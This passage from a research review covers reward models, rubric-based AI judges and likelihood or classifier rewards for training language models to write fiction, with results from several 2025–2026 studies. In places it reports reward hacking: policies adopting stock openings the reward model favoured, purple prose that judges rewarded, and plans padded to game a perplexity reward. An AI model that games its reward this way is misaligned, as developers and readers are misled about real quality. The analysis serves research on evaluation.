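Differences in training may explain this. The model that did worse with reasons had learned to imitate explanations by GPT-4.1. The model in *Rewarding Creativity* also began by imitating another AI's assessments, which got it to 63.1%. It then went through GRPO, with a reward of +1 for each correct verdict and −1 for each wrong one, which added the last five points. The amount of data could also matter. With tens of thousands of pairs from one forum, a model that gives only a score can learn the forum's habits directly. A model with fewer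 pairs may gain more from writing out reasons that draw on what it learned about stories in earlier training.

All these comparisons used AI judges from 2024 and 2025, which are well behind the models available in late 2026, so the trained models' lead of five to nine points may have shrunk or disappeared.

### Ranking systems and ranking stories

A reward model that often misjudges individual pairs of stories can still identify which of two systems writes better. Suppose system X writes the better story for 80% of prompts, and a reward model judges any given pair correctly 60% of the time. X will win 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of the comparisons. Over 1,000 prompts, the standard error of that figure is about 1.6 points, so X will almost certainly come out ahead. A reward model that ranks systems as humans do may therefore still be poor at ranking four similar rollouts from one policy, which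 is what GRPO needs.

A policy learns from thousands of comparisons, so some of the reward model's errors cancel out. A reward model that is right 60% of the time could still improve a policy if its mistakes were random. Consistent mistakes are the danger, because if the reward model overrates long stories, more comparisons only make the policy more likely to write long ones.

### What training against these models achieved

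*Rewarding Creativity* provides the most direct evidence that a better reward model leads to better stories. Its training method, RLCS (Reinforcement Learning for Creative Storytelling), starts from a large language model trained on about 5,000 passages from published novels, each up to 2,000 characters long, and then trains it further with GRPO. The reward model, which writes assessments, can only compare two texts, so RLCS picks one rollout in each group at random as a reference. Every other rollout gets +1 if the reward model prefers it to the reference and −1 if not. This is crude because if the reference happens to be the worst of its group, all the others get the same +1.

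The reward model disagrees with screenwriters on nearly a third of pairs, but it was evidently accurate enough to improve a policy trained with it. On 300 new prompts, human annotators preferred the trained policy's stories to those of the same policy before reward training in 72.4% of comparisons and the reverse in 17.5%, with ties making up the rest. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the trained policy won 59.1% of comparisons and lost 25.4%. It also won 62.7% of comparisons with a policy trained in the same way using the bare-score reward model, but that was a weak baseline because the bare-score model's 54.1% accuracy was barely better than guessing.

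A model of writing quality may not measure whether a text does what the user asked. In *RLMR*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry model on 200,000 human-labelled pairs and used it as the only reward for a 32-billion-parameter policy. The policy's score on WritingBench, a writing test marked by an AI judge, rose from 6.14 to 7.05. However, its accuracy on a test of precise instruction-following fell from 83.4% to 80.4%, and its answers grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average. When the researchers instead rewarded the policy only for meeting constraints, such as word limits, its writing score fell to 5.73.

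Their solution was to subtract a penalty from every rollout that breaks a constraint, and to make it just large enough that the rollout ends up below the group's average. For n rollouts, of which k break a constraint, the penalty δ is

δ = (n·v + n·γ − S) / (n − k)

where v is the highest reward among the offending rollouts, S is the sum of all the rewards and γ is a safety margin. Take three rollouts with rewards of 8, 8 and 3, where the second exceeds the word limit, and let γ be 1. The penalty is (24 + 3 − 19) / 2 = 4, so the rewards become 8, 4 and 3. Their mean is 5 and the advantages are +1.39, −0.46 and −0.93. Without the penalty, the first two rollouts would each have had an advantage of +0.71, and training would have encouraged the one that ignored the limit just as strongly. (If every rollout breaks a constraint, the formula divides by zero, and the researchers discard the group.)

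With this method, the same policy scored 7.93 on WritingBench and 86.7% on the instruction test. Liao and colleagues also had people compare results on 200 tasks, and report that the new method won 45.5% of comparisons with the quality-only policy and 33.5% with a policy trained on a plain average of the two rewards. Their abstract gives a win rate of 72.75%, which equals 45.5% plus half of the remaining 54.5%. Adding that half would make sense only if all the remaining comparisons were ties, so the lower figures are safer to rely on.

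Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, worked with the longest outputs, up to 14,000 tokens. They combined three rewards. A Bradley-Terry model scored the writing, a format check penalized repetition and departures from a set layout, and a length rule gave full marks within a target range and less outside it. With a range of 2,700 to 3,300 words, for example, a 1,350-word answer would score 1,350 / 2,700 = 0.5. Averaging the raw rewards would have let one dominate because their scales differed, so the researchers converted each into an advantage first.

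The resulting model scored 8.69 on WritingBench, ahead of much larger systems such as DeepSeek-R1 (8.55). But literature and art was its weakest domain, where it scored 8.4 to DeepSeek-R1's 8.6. Part of the overall score came from a stage before training by reward, when the policy was trained on 30 billion tokens of extra text, mostly books. Without that stage, it scored 8.12. AI judges produced nearly all of these results. Three human annotators compared the model with two rivals and also favoured it, though they called more ties than the AI judge did. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the policy learned some tricks, such as opening with "Early morning" and other stock phrases because the writing model scored them highly.

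### From short stories to novels

A 100,000-word novel is about 180 times as long as the average Reddit story in Fein and colleagues' data, which excluded anything over 2,048 tokens, and about 33 times as long as the average story in the *StoryAlign* test. Even LongWriter-Zero's 14,000 tokens, which had to cover both its planning and the finished text, would hold only about a tenth of a novel.

Some of what these reward models learn from short stories should carry over to novels, because clumsy dialogue is a flaw at any length and a distinctive voice is usually noticeable within a page. But stories of a few hundred words contain no examples of a friendship that sours over 300 pages, a detail in chapter 3 that turns out to matter in chapter 30, a middle that drags, or a quarrel repeated until the reader loses patience. A current language model can process a whole novel and output a score for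 it, but nothing in its training has connected that score to any of these things.

Some lessons from short fiction might even be harmful when applied to novels. A twist is a good way to end a 550-word story, but a novel with a twist every 550 words would be exhausting to read. Long passages of world-building counted against stories on Reddit, perhaps because very short stories have little room for them. Fantasy novels have more room, and many people read them for the world-building.

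To measure how much of an existing reward model's accuracy carries over to novels, a developer could ask readers to compare 200 pairs of unfamiliar novels, with one reader per pair, and see how often the model agrees with them. This would take about 2,700 hours, less than 1% of the 400,000 hours needed to collect a training set of novel comparisons. The margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way, small enough to distinguish 65% accuracy from guessing.

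## Can an AI judge with written criteria stand in for readers?

Training a reward model takes tens of thousands of comparisons. A developer can avoid collecting them by writing down what makes a story good and having an AI judge use that description to score each story the model writes during training. The judge can score a short story for less than a cent, and it can score plot, dialogue and style separately, so the developer can see which of them is improving. But its scores may favour prose that readers find tiresome, and this will go uncorrected unless someone checks.

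### How a rubric becomes a reward

The simplest rubric reward is a weighted average. The judge scores the story on each criterion, and a program combines the scores and subtracts penalties for faults. If plot counts twice as much as dialogue, a story with 8 for plot and 5 for dialogue gets (2 × 8 + 5) / 3 = 7, before any penalties.

Rajendhran and colleagues used a far more detailed rubric for POLARIS, the small run whose 6,400 stories would have taken people about 1,020 hours to read. The judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, could award up to 100 points across six strengths and deduct up to 151 across ten faults. Criteria with higher maximums counted for more.

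| Strength | Points | Fault | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the prompt | 15 | Breaking the prompt's rules | 15 |
| Plot, pacing and ending | 20 | Contradictions, confused point of view | 20 |
| Depth of character | 15 | Stock phrases | 15 |
| Distinctive voice | 15 | Summary in place of scenes | 15 |
| Setting and sensory detail | 20 | Over-explaining and repetition | 15 |
| Theme and emotion | 15 | Drift and padding | 20 |
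| | | Stilted dialogue | 15 |
| | | Spelling, grammar and formatting | 8 |
| | | Predictability | 8 |
| | | Overwrought or meaningless language | 20 |

The researchers also described what the scores mean. For plot, 0–5 means the story feels arbitrary or stalled, and 17–20 means every section contributes to the story and the ending feels earned. The judge has to justify each score and can't deduct points for a fault without quoting an example from the story. If one problem fits several faults, the judge should count it mainly under the best match. Since no list can be complete, the judge can also add up to 8 points for a specific merit that isn't listed and deduct up to 8 for an unlisted failing. The total can range from −159 to 108.

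Very short stories tended to get inflated scores because they gave the judge fewer sentences in which to find faults. A program therefore measures length and repetition, and computes the reward as

reward = (g × quality − 1.5 × repetition − 0.8 × length error − blank) × ℓ

Here quality is the judge's total divided by 108, and "blank" is 1 for an output that is nearly empty or under 150 words and 0 otherwise. The gate g is 1 for a normal story. It shrinks as repetition increases and falls to 0 if the text is extremely repetitive, blank or very far from the requested length, so such a text gets no credit for quality. The factor ℓ is the square root of the ratio of the story's length to the target length, with a minimum of 0.15. The final reward is always between −2 and 2.

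Suppose the requested length is 3,000 words and the judge awards 75 points for strengths and deducts 30 for faults. Quality is then 45 / 108 = 0.42, which is also the reward for a 3,000-word story without repetition. A 1,500-word story with the same points is below the accepted range, which starts at 2,550 words, so its length error is 1 − 1,500 / 2,550 = 0.41. Its reward is (0.42 − 0.8 × 0.41) × √0.5, or about 0.06. Repetition needs a similar check because when Rajendhran and colleagues tested LongWriter-Zero on their own prompts, 58% of the lines in a typical story were exact copies of earlier lines.

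### A human story in every group

Rajendhran and colleagues expected the rollouts' rewards to become more alike as training went on, which could slow or stall learning. To prevent this, they added a published story to each group of five rollouts. The 1,388 stories, by 431 authors, came from 100 anthologies they had bought, and none was longer than 4,000 words. For each story, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a prompt that could have led to it.

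The judge scores the human story in the same way as the rollouts, but the group's mean and standard deviation come from the rollouts alone. The human story's advantage is

A* = α × (r* − mean) / standard deviation

where r* is its reward and α rises from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 steps. Training then makes the policy more likely to write that story, token by token, just as it would for a good rollout.

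Suppose the five rollouts score 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, and the human story scores 0.6. The rollouts' standard deviation is 0.063, so the best rollout has an advantage of +1.58 and the human story, with α at 0.4, has +1.26. If the rollouts instead score 0.35, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.45, the best one still has +1.58, but the human story's advantage doubles to +2.53. The human story therefore influences training most when the rollouts' scores differ least. The method depends on a judge that can recognize good human writing, because if the judge scored the human story below the rollouts' average, the story's advantage would be negative and training would push the policy away from the published author's prose.

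The run took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, which would cost about $400 to rent. The judge added roughly $60, bringing the total to just under $500.

### What the training achieved

Rajendhran and colleagues compared three ways of training Qwen3.5-9B, a freely available model with nine billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). POLARIS used the method above, plain GRPO used six rollouts and no human story, and imitation trained the model to predict the anthology stories word by word. They tested the results on 180 new prompts that requested between 1,000 and 12,000 words. GPT-5.4 applied the rubric, so the policy couldn't benefit from having learned Gemini 3 Flash's quirks.

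| Writer | Average score | Score for requests of 8,000–12,000 words | Length of those stories, relative to the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 18.5 | −11.8 | 0.88 |
| After imitation | −60.6 | −71.2 | 0.91 |
| After plain GRPO | 49.7 | 37.7 | 0.70 |
| After POLARIS | 52.1 | 44.1 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, three times the size | 42.8 | 24.6 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.4 | 59.5 | 0.94 |
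| Published human stories | 68.7 | 71.4 | 1.00 |

Most of the gain came from the rubric reward. Plain GRPO raised the average score by 31.2 points, and the human stories added only another 2.4. The stories added 6.4 points on the longest requests, but some of that could be luck, because each method had only one training run and only 30 prompts were that long. On LongBench-Write, a test with different prompts and criteria, plain GRPO scored slightly higher than the version with human stories, 82.1 to 81.2.

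The trained policy wrote much longer stories than any it had seen in training without a collapse in quality, although it typically wrote about 7,200 words when asked for 10,000. The human stories in the test didn't get worse with length at all.

The model trained by imitation did badly. It wrote about four times the requested length for the shortest prompts, and its stories lacked characters, plot and coherence. Yet it scored 41.9 under the official formula of another rubric, EQ-Bench Longform, well above the untrained model's 32.2 and not far below POLARIS's 45.7. The formula gives five times the usual weight to avoiding forced metaphors, and the imitation model's flat prose contained hardly any metaphors. When Rajendhran and colleagues weighted all 12 criteria equally, the imitation model scored 26.0, the untrained model 42.6 and POLARIS 59.8. The judge's scores for the individual criteria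 were the same in both cases, so the imitation model's high score under the official formula was due to the weights alone.

### What two human raters thought

Rajendhran and colleagues also hired two native English speakers with experience in copyediting or freelance writing. For each of 20 prompts, both raters scored a text from POLARIS, one from the untrained model and one from the larger Qwen3.5-27B, without knowing which was which. This gave 40 comparisons for each pair of models. Against the untrained model, POLARIS won 23, lost 9 and tied 8. Counting a tie as half a win gives a win rate of 67.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 55% to 80%. Against the larger model, its win rate was 51.2%, which is effectively a tie.

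This is good evidence that the judge's scores led to writing people prefer, but it covers less than the automatic tests. The prompts came from two other collections, and some weren't for stories, including one for a wedding speech and one for the background section of a paper about supermarket software. The raters didn't compare POLARIS with plain GRPO or published fiction, so the evidence on those comparisons comes from AI judges, as does the evidence on requests of up to 12,000 words. The raters' scores also differed by an average of more than one point on a five-point scale.

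Both raters often admired POLARIS's ambition but complained that its writing was overdone, with heavy language, too much jargon and too many details that contradicted each other. In a story about a hacker on a first date, the narrator describes the evening in terms of firewalls and data packets. One rater enjoyed this but lost track of the logic, while the other got no sense of the date or where it took place. One rater gave a ghost story 4 out of 5 overall, and the other, who found it bizarre and not scary, gave it 1. They gave it 3 and 2 for coherence, while the AI judge gave it 5 out of 5.

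While developing the rubric, the researchers noticed that models trained to score well on the strengths consistently wrote purple prose, so they added a fault for overwrought or meaningless language, worth up to 20 points. The judge can apply it even when each metaphor is good, if there are so many that the reader never gets a rest in a plain sentence.

The new criterion had little effect. EQ-Bench Longform scores purple prose from 0 to 20, where higher is worse. GPT-5.4, the judge, gave the untrained model 15.5 and POLARIS 14.5. The score for forced metaphor fell from 17.4 to 16.3. Over the same training, the score for weak dialogue fell from 11.8 to 5.5, so the policy could correct some faults. GPT-5.4's own stories got 6.8 for purple prose, so the judge's scores did distinguish between degrees of it. Rajendhran and colleagues suggest that the style may be too deeply ingrained in the starting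 model for a short run to remove. Gemini 3 Flash may also have been more lenient during training, or the points available for voice and sensory detail may have cancelled out the deduction. A longer run without the new criterion would help to separate these explanations.

### Changing the criteria during training

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) changes the rubric during a run, rather than between runs as in POLARIS. Its premise is that fixed rubrics stop being useful. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, with a fixed rubric, the reward rose almost to its maximum, but its stories' win rate against the untrained model's stories levelled off at around 55–65%.

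Their judge is a frozen copy of the model as it was before training. They argue that recognizing a good story is easier than writing one, so a model can supervise writing that it couldn't produce reliably. To test this, they had a model write several stories for a prompt, compare them in pairs and choose the best. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen stories to single attempts, by a margin that grew with the number of stories and was larger for an eight-billion-parameter model than for a four-billion one. This supports their argument only if GPT-5.2 is a good judge of fiction.

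During training, the judge compares every pair of rollouts in a group on one criterion at a time, and a rollout's score on that criterion is the share of the others it beats. Training begins with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the older ones share the other half equally. With four criteria, the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6. A rollout that beats 60% of the others on the newest criterion, and 90%, 60% and 30% on the older ones, gets a total score of 0.5 × 0.6 + (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3) / 6 = 0.6.

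Pairwise scores can't all rise to the maximum, as absolute scores can, because every win for one rollout is a loss for another. The new criteria also reduce the value of anything the policy has learned to do just to score well on the old ones. However, pairwise scoring requires much more judging. Eight rollouts need only 8 absolute scores, but they need 28 comparisons for each criterion.

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, human readers preferred stories from a model trained with changing criteria over the untrained model's stories 70.5% of the time. In a separate test with GPT-5.2 as judge, this model scored 73.9%, compared with 57.5% for a model trained on a fixed rubric. The model trained with changing criteria also kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, while the fixed-rubric model stalled within a few hundred. But on another writing benchmark, the two trained models scored 80.9 and 80.3,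 only slightly above the untrained model's 77.0, so the advantage of changing the criteria depends on the test.

The rubric stops changing once the last criterion has been added. The policy then has a fixed target again, and the last criterion keeps half of the weight. A developer who wants to train for longer has to think of more criteria, and the readers' complaints about POLARIS would be a sensible source. But new criteria help only if the judge can recognize the qualities they describe.

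### Do AI judges prefer AI prose?

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, compared an AI judge with ordinary readers. They took 100 human stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum and had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write another 100, each 200–500 words long. A group of 115 volunteers rated the stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities. The AI judge, Llama-3.3-70B, rated each quality in a separate request. Neither the volunteers nor the judge was told who had written each story.

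| Quality | Readers: human stories | Readers: AI stories | AI judge: human stories | AI judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

The readers' ratings of the two sets of stories differed by a statistically significant amount only on authenticity and elaboration (richness of detail), where the AI stories scored higher. The judge rated the AI stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities.

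The judge's preference for AI prose varied a lot from one quality to another. It was clearest in novelty, where the judge's gap between human and AI stories was 0.70 and the readers' was 0.15. For overall creativity, the gaps were nearly equal, at 0.10 for the judge and 0.11 for the readers. The judge's 0.10 gap was statistically significant only because nearly all its scores were 5, which left very little variation. Tutone and colleagues call the pattern self-preference, but the judge, Llama, wrote none of the stories, so the preference is for AI prose in general.

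The bunching of scores at 5 is a bigger problem for training than the gap. The judge gave every AI story a 5 for creativity, originality, fluency, value and two other qualities. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of stories with tied scores, so this judge's creativity score would be useless for training on stories like these. A more detailed rubric spreads the scores out, which is one reason to prefer a scale like the one in POLARIS.

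The judge also ranked the human stories differently from the readers. Kendall's tau was 0.23 for creativity, 0.31 for elaboration and 0.01 for surprise. These figures understate the judge's accuracy, because each story had only 2.2 ratings on average and the raters were volunteers, not a panel of experts. If a single reader's reliability was 0.20, the Spearman-Brown formula gives their average a reliability of about 0.36, and even a judge that ranked the stories perfectly by true quality would reach a tau of only about 0.4. Most of the raters were also native Italian speakers and could read the stories in machine translation. But noisy ratings don't explain why the judge agreed somewhat with readers about elaboration and not at all about surprise. Its creativity scores correlated most strongly with its elaboration scores and not at all with its surprise scores. A policy trained on those creativity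 scores would probably learn to add detail.

Simple formulas were no better than the judge. For example, the Creativity Index, which scores a text by how little of its wording already appears on the web, had a correlation of 0.07 with the readers' creativity ratings.

Llama-3.3-70B was well behind the best models when this study appeared, but newer judges have related problems. Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, had OpenAI's models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, rate the literary quality of short texts out of ten. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), he started with a few plain sentences about a man on a rainy street who notices a surveillance camera, then substituted words from categories such as film noir, the body and technical jargon until almost no meaning was left. One of the most extreme versions included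 "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". The models consistently rated such nonsense above the plain text, even when they reasoned before answering.

Heilig's work had not been peer-reviewed when the article appeared in March 2026, and OpenAI has since released newer models. He had published a similar experiment in August 2025, and later noticed that GPT called some of his phrases a "literary experiment". He took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had taught the model to recognize them. If so, that training did not prevent the effect with other phrases, since GPT-5.4 was also fooled by nonsense.

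This result may help to explain the purple prose in POLARIS, since a judge that gives high marks to grand, meaningless sentences would reward a policy for writing them. The connection is plausible but untested, because Heilig tested OpenAI's models as judges with a single score for literary quality, whereas POLARIS used a Google judge and a long rubric. POLARIS's final rubric includes a deduction for sentences that sound meaningful but aren't. Running that rubric on Heilig's texts would be an easy way to test whether explicit criteria stop a judge from rewarding such sentences.

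Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved in the research, told AFP that it was unclear whether people are so different from AI. Many readers have been impressed by prose they didn't understand. But different people fall for different things, while a single AI judge has the same weakness on every rollout in a run.

### Checking one judge with another

Rajendhran and colleagues used a different company's model for the final test, which makes it less likely that a policy scores well only by exploiting one judge's quirks. They also repeated two of their tests with Claude Sonnet 5, from Anthropic. On LongBench-Write, Claude's overall scores ranked five models in the same order as the original judge's, although its quality scores were 15 to 21 points lower. In pairwise comparisons on another set of prompts, the only change in the order was that Qwen3.5-27B overtook Gemma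 4 31B, a Google model that the original judge had placed almost level with it.

This doesn't rule out a bias that all these judges share. Comparing AI stories only with each other can't reveal a shared preference for AI prose, so comparisons with human stories are more informative. GPT-5.4 scored its own stories above the published human ones, 72.4 to 68.7, which could be favouritism or a fair assessment. In an earlier comparison, Rajendhran and colleagues had three judges score both sets of stories with an older version of their rubric and with EQ-Bench Longform.

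| Judge | GPT-5.4's lead over published stories, older POLARIS rubric | The same lead, EQ-Bench Longform |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +10.1 | −6.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +1.8 | −3.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | +5.5 | +1.9 |

With the older POLARIS rubric, all three judges put GPT-5.4's stories ahead of the published ones, so favouritism towards its own work can't be the whole explanation. With the other rubric, both Gemini judges reversed their verdict and preferred the published stories. No people compared the two sets of stories, so we can't tell which rubric was closer to readers' opinions.

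Comparing stories in pairs avoids the bunching of scores at 5, but an AI judge may favour a story because it comes first or second. Rajendhran and colleagues tested this by showing each pair in both orders. For pairs with a gap of 15 to 30 points on the rubric, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict both times in only 31% of cases, and Gemini 3 Flash in 64%. They reached 87% and 99% respectively only when the gap was above 60 points. Asking in both orders and averaging removes the position bias, but for close pairs the result may be little more than noise.

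Rubric scores and direct comparisons can also contradict each other. On the older rubric, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave Claude Opus 4.6's stories an average of 83.0 and GPT-5.4-mini's stories an average of 74.9. When it compared the two models' stories directly, it chose Opus's only 9% of the time.

Absolute scores are noisy for similar stories too. When GPT-5.4 scored 20 stories three times each with the older rubric, its reliability was 0.97, but the stories ranged from barely readable to polished. Repeated scores for the same story still had a standard deviation of 8.3 points. If the true quality of the rollouts in a group has a standard deviation of 10 points, the reliability within that group is only 10² / (10² + 8.3²) = 0.59. Averaging several scores for each rollout would reduce this noise with little extra compute, but it would not reduce consistent bias.

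Only human readers can reveal a bias that all the AI judges share. Human checks are far more expensive than AI judging, even for short texts. In the POLARIS test, two raters cost $650 for 120 readings, or about $5.40 per reading. Screening brought the total to $750, which was 1.5 times as much as training the model. The test's 40 comparisons were enough to detect a win rate of 67.5%. Telling a policy that wins 55% of the time from one that wins 50% would take around 400 comparisons, which would cost about $4,300 at two readings each.

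## Can existing books supply the signal without new human ratings?

A published novel already reflects some human judgment. The writer chose its sentences over others, an editor probably made cuts, and a publisher thought people would pay to read the result. If developers could reward a model for writing that comes close to such books, they would need no new human ratings. Rajendhran and colleagues added published stories to their training groups, but still used an AI judge to score them. Other researchers have tried to get the reward from the books alone.

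### Why good prediction is not good writing

Next-word training already pulls a model towards existing books. Researchers measure its success with perplexity, which for a text of N tokens is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p_i)

where p_i is the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, meaning that the model was as uncertain on average as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

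A developer can't simply reward a policy for writing text with low perplexity. A page that repeats one sentence fifty times has very low perplexity, because after a few repetitions the next word is almost certain. Clichés also lower perplexity because they are easy to predict.

A model that predicts good novels well does not necessarily write well. Most tokens in any novel are fairly predictable, such as the "of" after "in spite", so the few choices that distinguish a great book hardly affect the average prediction error. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) also points out that the model continues an expert's text during training but continues its own when it writes, so an early mistake can lead to more.

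### Rewarding a plan that helps to predict the next chapter

Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, used perplexity less directly. They trained a policy to plan the next chapter of a real novel and rewarded plans that made the author's actual chapter easier to predict.

The policy starts with a sketch of the whole story, a summary of the book so far, descriptions of the three main characters, the full text of the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It reasons about this material and writes a detailed plan. A second model, a frozen copy of the policy from before training, then calculates the perplexity of the real next chapter twice, once with the plan and once without it. The improvement I is the percentage fall:

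I = (1 − PPL with plan / PPL without plan) × 100

| Improvement I | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05% | 0 |
| 0.05% to just under 1% | 0.5 |
| 1% to just under 2% | 0.9 |
| 2% or more | 1 |

Suppose the real chapter has a perplexity of 12.00 without the plan and 11.80 with it. The improvement is 1 − 11.80 / 12.00, or 1.7%, and the plan scores 0.9. A full score of 1 would have required a perplexity of 11.76. This small improvement applies to every token, so over a chapter of 2,500 tokens, about the average in the study, it makes the exact text more than a billion billion times as probable, though still extremely improbable.

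The low first threshold matters because, before training, the plans were slightly worse than no plan, with an average improvement of −0.06%. Giving half the reward for a very small gain meant that GRPO, with 16 plans per prompt, had some plans to reinforce. The policy doesn't write any chapters during training. The frozen model only calculates probabilities for an existing chapter, so scoring a plan takes seconds of computing and no human reading.

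Gurung and Lapata bought 30 popular or acclaimed novels published in 2024 or later, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in earlier training. They used 22 for training, which gave 1,004 chapters, and kept four for validation and four for the final test. They left out the first two and last two chapters of every book, so the policy was not trained on openings or endings.

### What readers thought of the chapters

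For the test, the frozen model wrote chapters from the trained policy's plans. Gurung and Lapata compared these with chapters it wrote from an untrained model's plans and with no plan at all. They also fine-tuned a copy of the model on the real chapters, which means that they continued its next-word training on them. The main experiments used Qwen 2.5 with seven billion parameters, a small model even in 2025. The judges worked in creative writing, and took about 30 minutes per comparison. One judge compared each of 20 pairs, with these overall preferences:

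| Comparison | First preferred | Second preferred | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained plan against no plan | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained plan against untrained plan | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| Trained plan against fine-tuned writer | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Untrained plan against no plan | 12 | 6 | 2 |

Planning seems to have helped. The evidence that the reward improved the plans is weaker because it depends on the 11 to 6 result. If the judges had no real preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in three. Across 60 judgments, the perplexity improvement correlated only weakly with the judges' preferences (rank correlation 0.33), and the judges themselves agreed only modestly (kappa 0.21 for overall preference). In early trials, people almost always preferred the author's real chapter to any of the generated ones.

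Fine-tuning on the chapters was the worst option by far. The fine-tuned model repeated itself so badly that the researchers cut off the worst loops before showing its chapters to the judges. They suspect it had too few books to learn from.

Results also varied by genre. Training raised the average perplexity improvement from 0.68% to 1.68% for science fiction, 0.50% to 1.11% for fantasy, 0.27% to 0.91% for romance and −0.33% to 0.60% for historical fiction. In science fiction, judges preferred chapters written from trained plans to those written with no plan in all five comparisons, but all five chapters came from one novel. In fantasy and romance, the trained plans won no more than half the comparisons, excluding ties.

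It is also unclear how much of what the policy learned was planning. In its reasoning and plans, the share of three-word sequences that didn't appear in the material it had been given fell from 61% before training to 30% after. It may therefore have learned partly to copy out details that the next chapter is likely to mention, which would help the frozen model predict names and events. One published example, for a chapter of Grady Hendrix's *Witchcraft for Wayward Girls*, is not encouraging. The untrained policy's plan sets out the chapter's events in order and improved perplexity by 1.50%. The trained policy's plan improved it by 2.58%, even though it skips to the end of the novel and keeps repeating that "the chapter ends with a sense of closure".

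### Later work on likelihood rewards

*Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) used the same next-chapter task and reward. *OPERA* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applied a related idea to general writing. For each prompt, it ranked the policy's 16 outputs by how probable each one made a reference text. An output that beat 12 of the other 15 scored 12/15, or 0.8. The calculation includes the finished answer as well as the reasoning, so an answer can probably score well just by sharing wording with the reference. A second reward counted the steps at which the policy reconsidered (marked by words like "wait" or "but") and the reference then became more probable.

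The gains from these rewards were mostly small. On EQ-Bench's creative writing test, an eight-billion-parameter model scored 65.3 at first, 71.9 after fine-tuning on examples of reasoning, and 72.9 after training with these rewards. Training with a rubric reward instead gave 71.5. The reward stage produced a larger gain on one other test, from 42.0 to 49.8. AI judges produced all these scores, so it's unclear whether a reader would notice the difference.

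Cai and colleagues got a worse result with likelihood rewards on poetry. With GPT-5 as the judge, a seven-billion-parameter model trained this way beat the expert's poem 3.9% of the time, compared with 1.2% before training and 5.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. A possible reason is that a request for a poem leaves almost everything open, so no amount of planning makes one particular poem much easier to predict. Gurung and Lapata's policy, by contrast, already had a synopsis of the chapter.

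### Rewarding text that passes for human

Another way to use existing books is to train a classifier to distinguish human text from the policy's text. The reward is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the rollout. As the policy improves, the developer retrains the classifier on the new output. The policy can earn a high reward without reproducing any particular book, as long as its text could plausibly have come from a similar one.

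If the classifier sees equal numbers of human and machine texts, its best possible estimate for a text y is

D(y) = h(y) / (h(y) + m(y))

where h(y) is how often people write such a text and m(y) is how often the policy does. A kind of text that people write four times as often as the policy gets 0.8. Once the policy writes everything exactly as often as people do, every text gets 0.5 and there is nothing left to learn. The formula contains no term for quality. Quality affects the reward only because the human texts are, on average, better.

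Cai and colleagues used a version of this for poetry. Their critic compares an expert's poem with the policy's poem on the same prompt and must either pick the expert's or declare a tie. The policy gets a reward of 1 when the critic picks its poem by mistake and a smaller reward for a tie. The critic gets 1 for a correct answer and also gets some reward for a tie. If that reward is 0.55, for example, the critic does best to declare a tie whenever it is less than 55% confident. Without the tie option, the critic's choices would become close to random as the policy approached the expert's level, and so would the policy's rewards. The critic also trains on old poems so that it can still recognize the signs it learned earlier that a poem came from the policy.

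The seven-billion-parameter model trained this way beat the expert's poem in 25.0% of GPT-5's comparisons, over four times the rate for fine-tuning. Smaller models won 17.2% and 7.8%. These results are a big improvement over the likelihood reward, but the models still lost most of the time. No people judged the poems, and GPT-5 may be biased toward AI-written verse.

A classifier uses whatever difference is easiest to find, which may have nothing to do with literary quality. If the human novels have curly quotation marks and the policy's have straight ones, the policy can earn a higher reward by changing its punctuation. Retraining the classifier stops this, but the next easiest difference may be just as trivial. The first reward model in *StoryAlign* probably failed for this reason.

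Labelling all expert text good and all policy text bad encourages a critic to learn style. For reasoning tasks, *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes also labelling the policy's text good when it reaches the expert's answer, and adding damaged expert text to the bad examples. Fiction has no final answer to compare, so only the use of damaged text can be applied directly, as in *StoryAlign*'s training pairs.

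*Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a classifier with an automatic check that the task was done correctly. Across three domains, the combination brought the policy's style closer to the human examples and made its outputs more varied, while keeping the gains in accuracy. The researchers warn that training remained somewhat unstable and that the features given to the classifier strongly influence what the policy imitates. The method also needs a reliable check of success, and there isn't one for a novel.

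### Fine-tuning on one author's works

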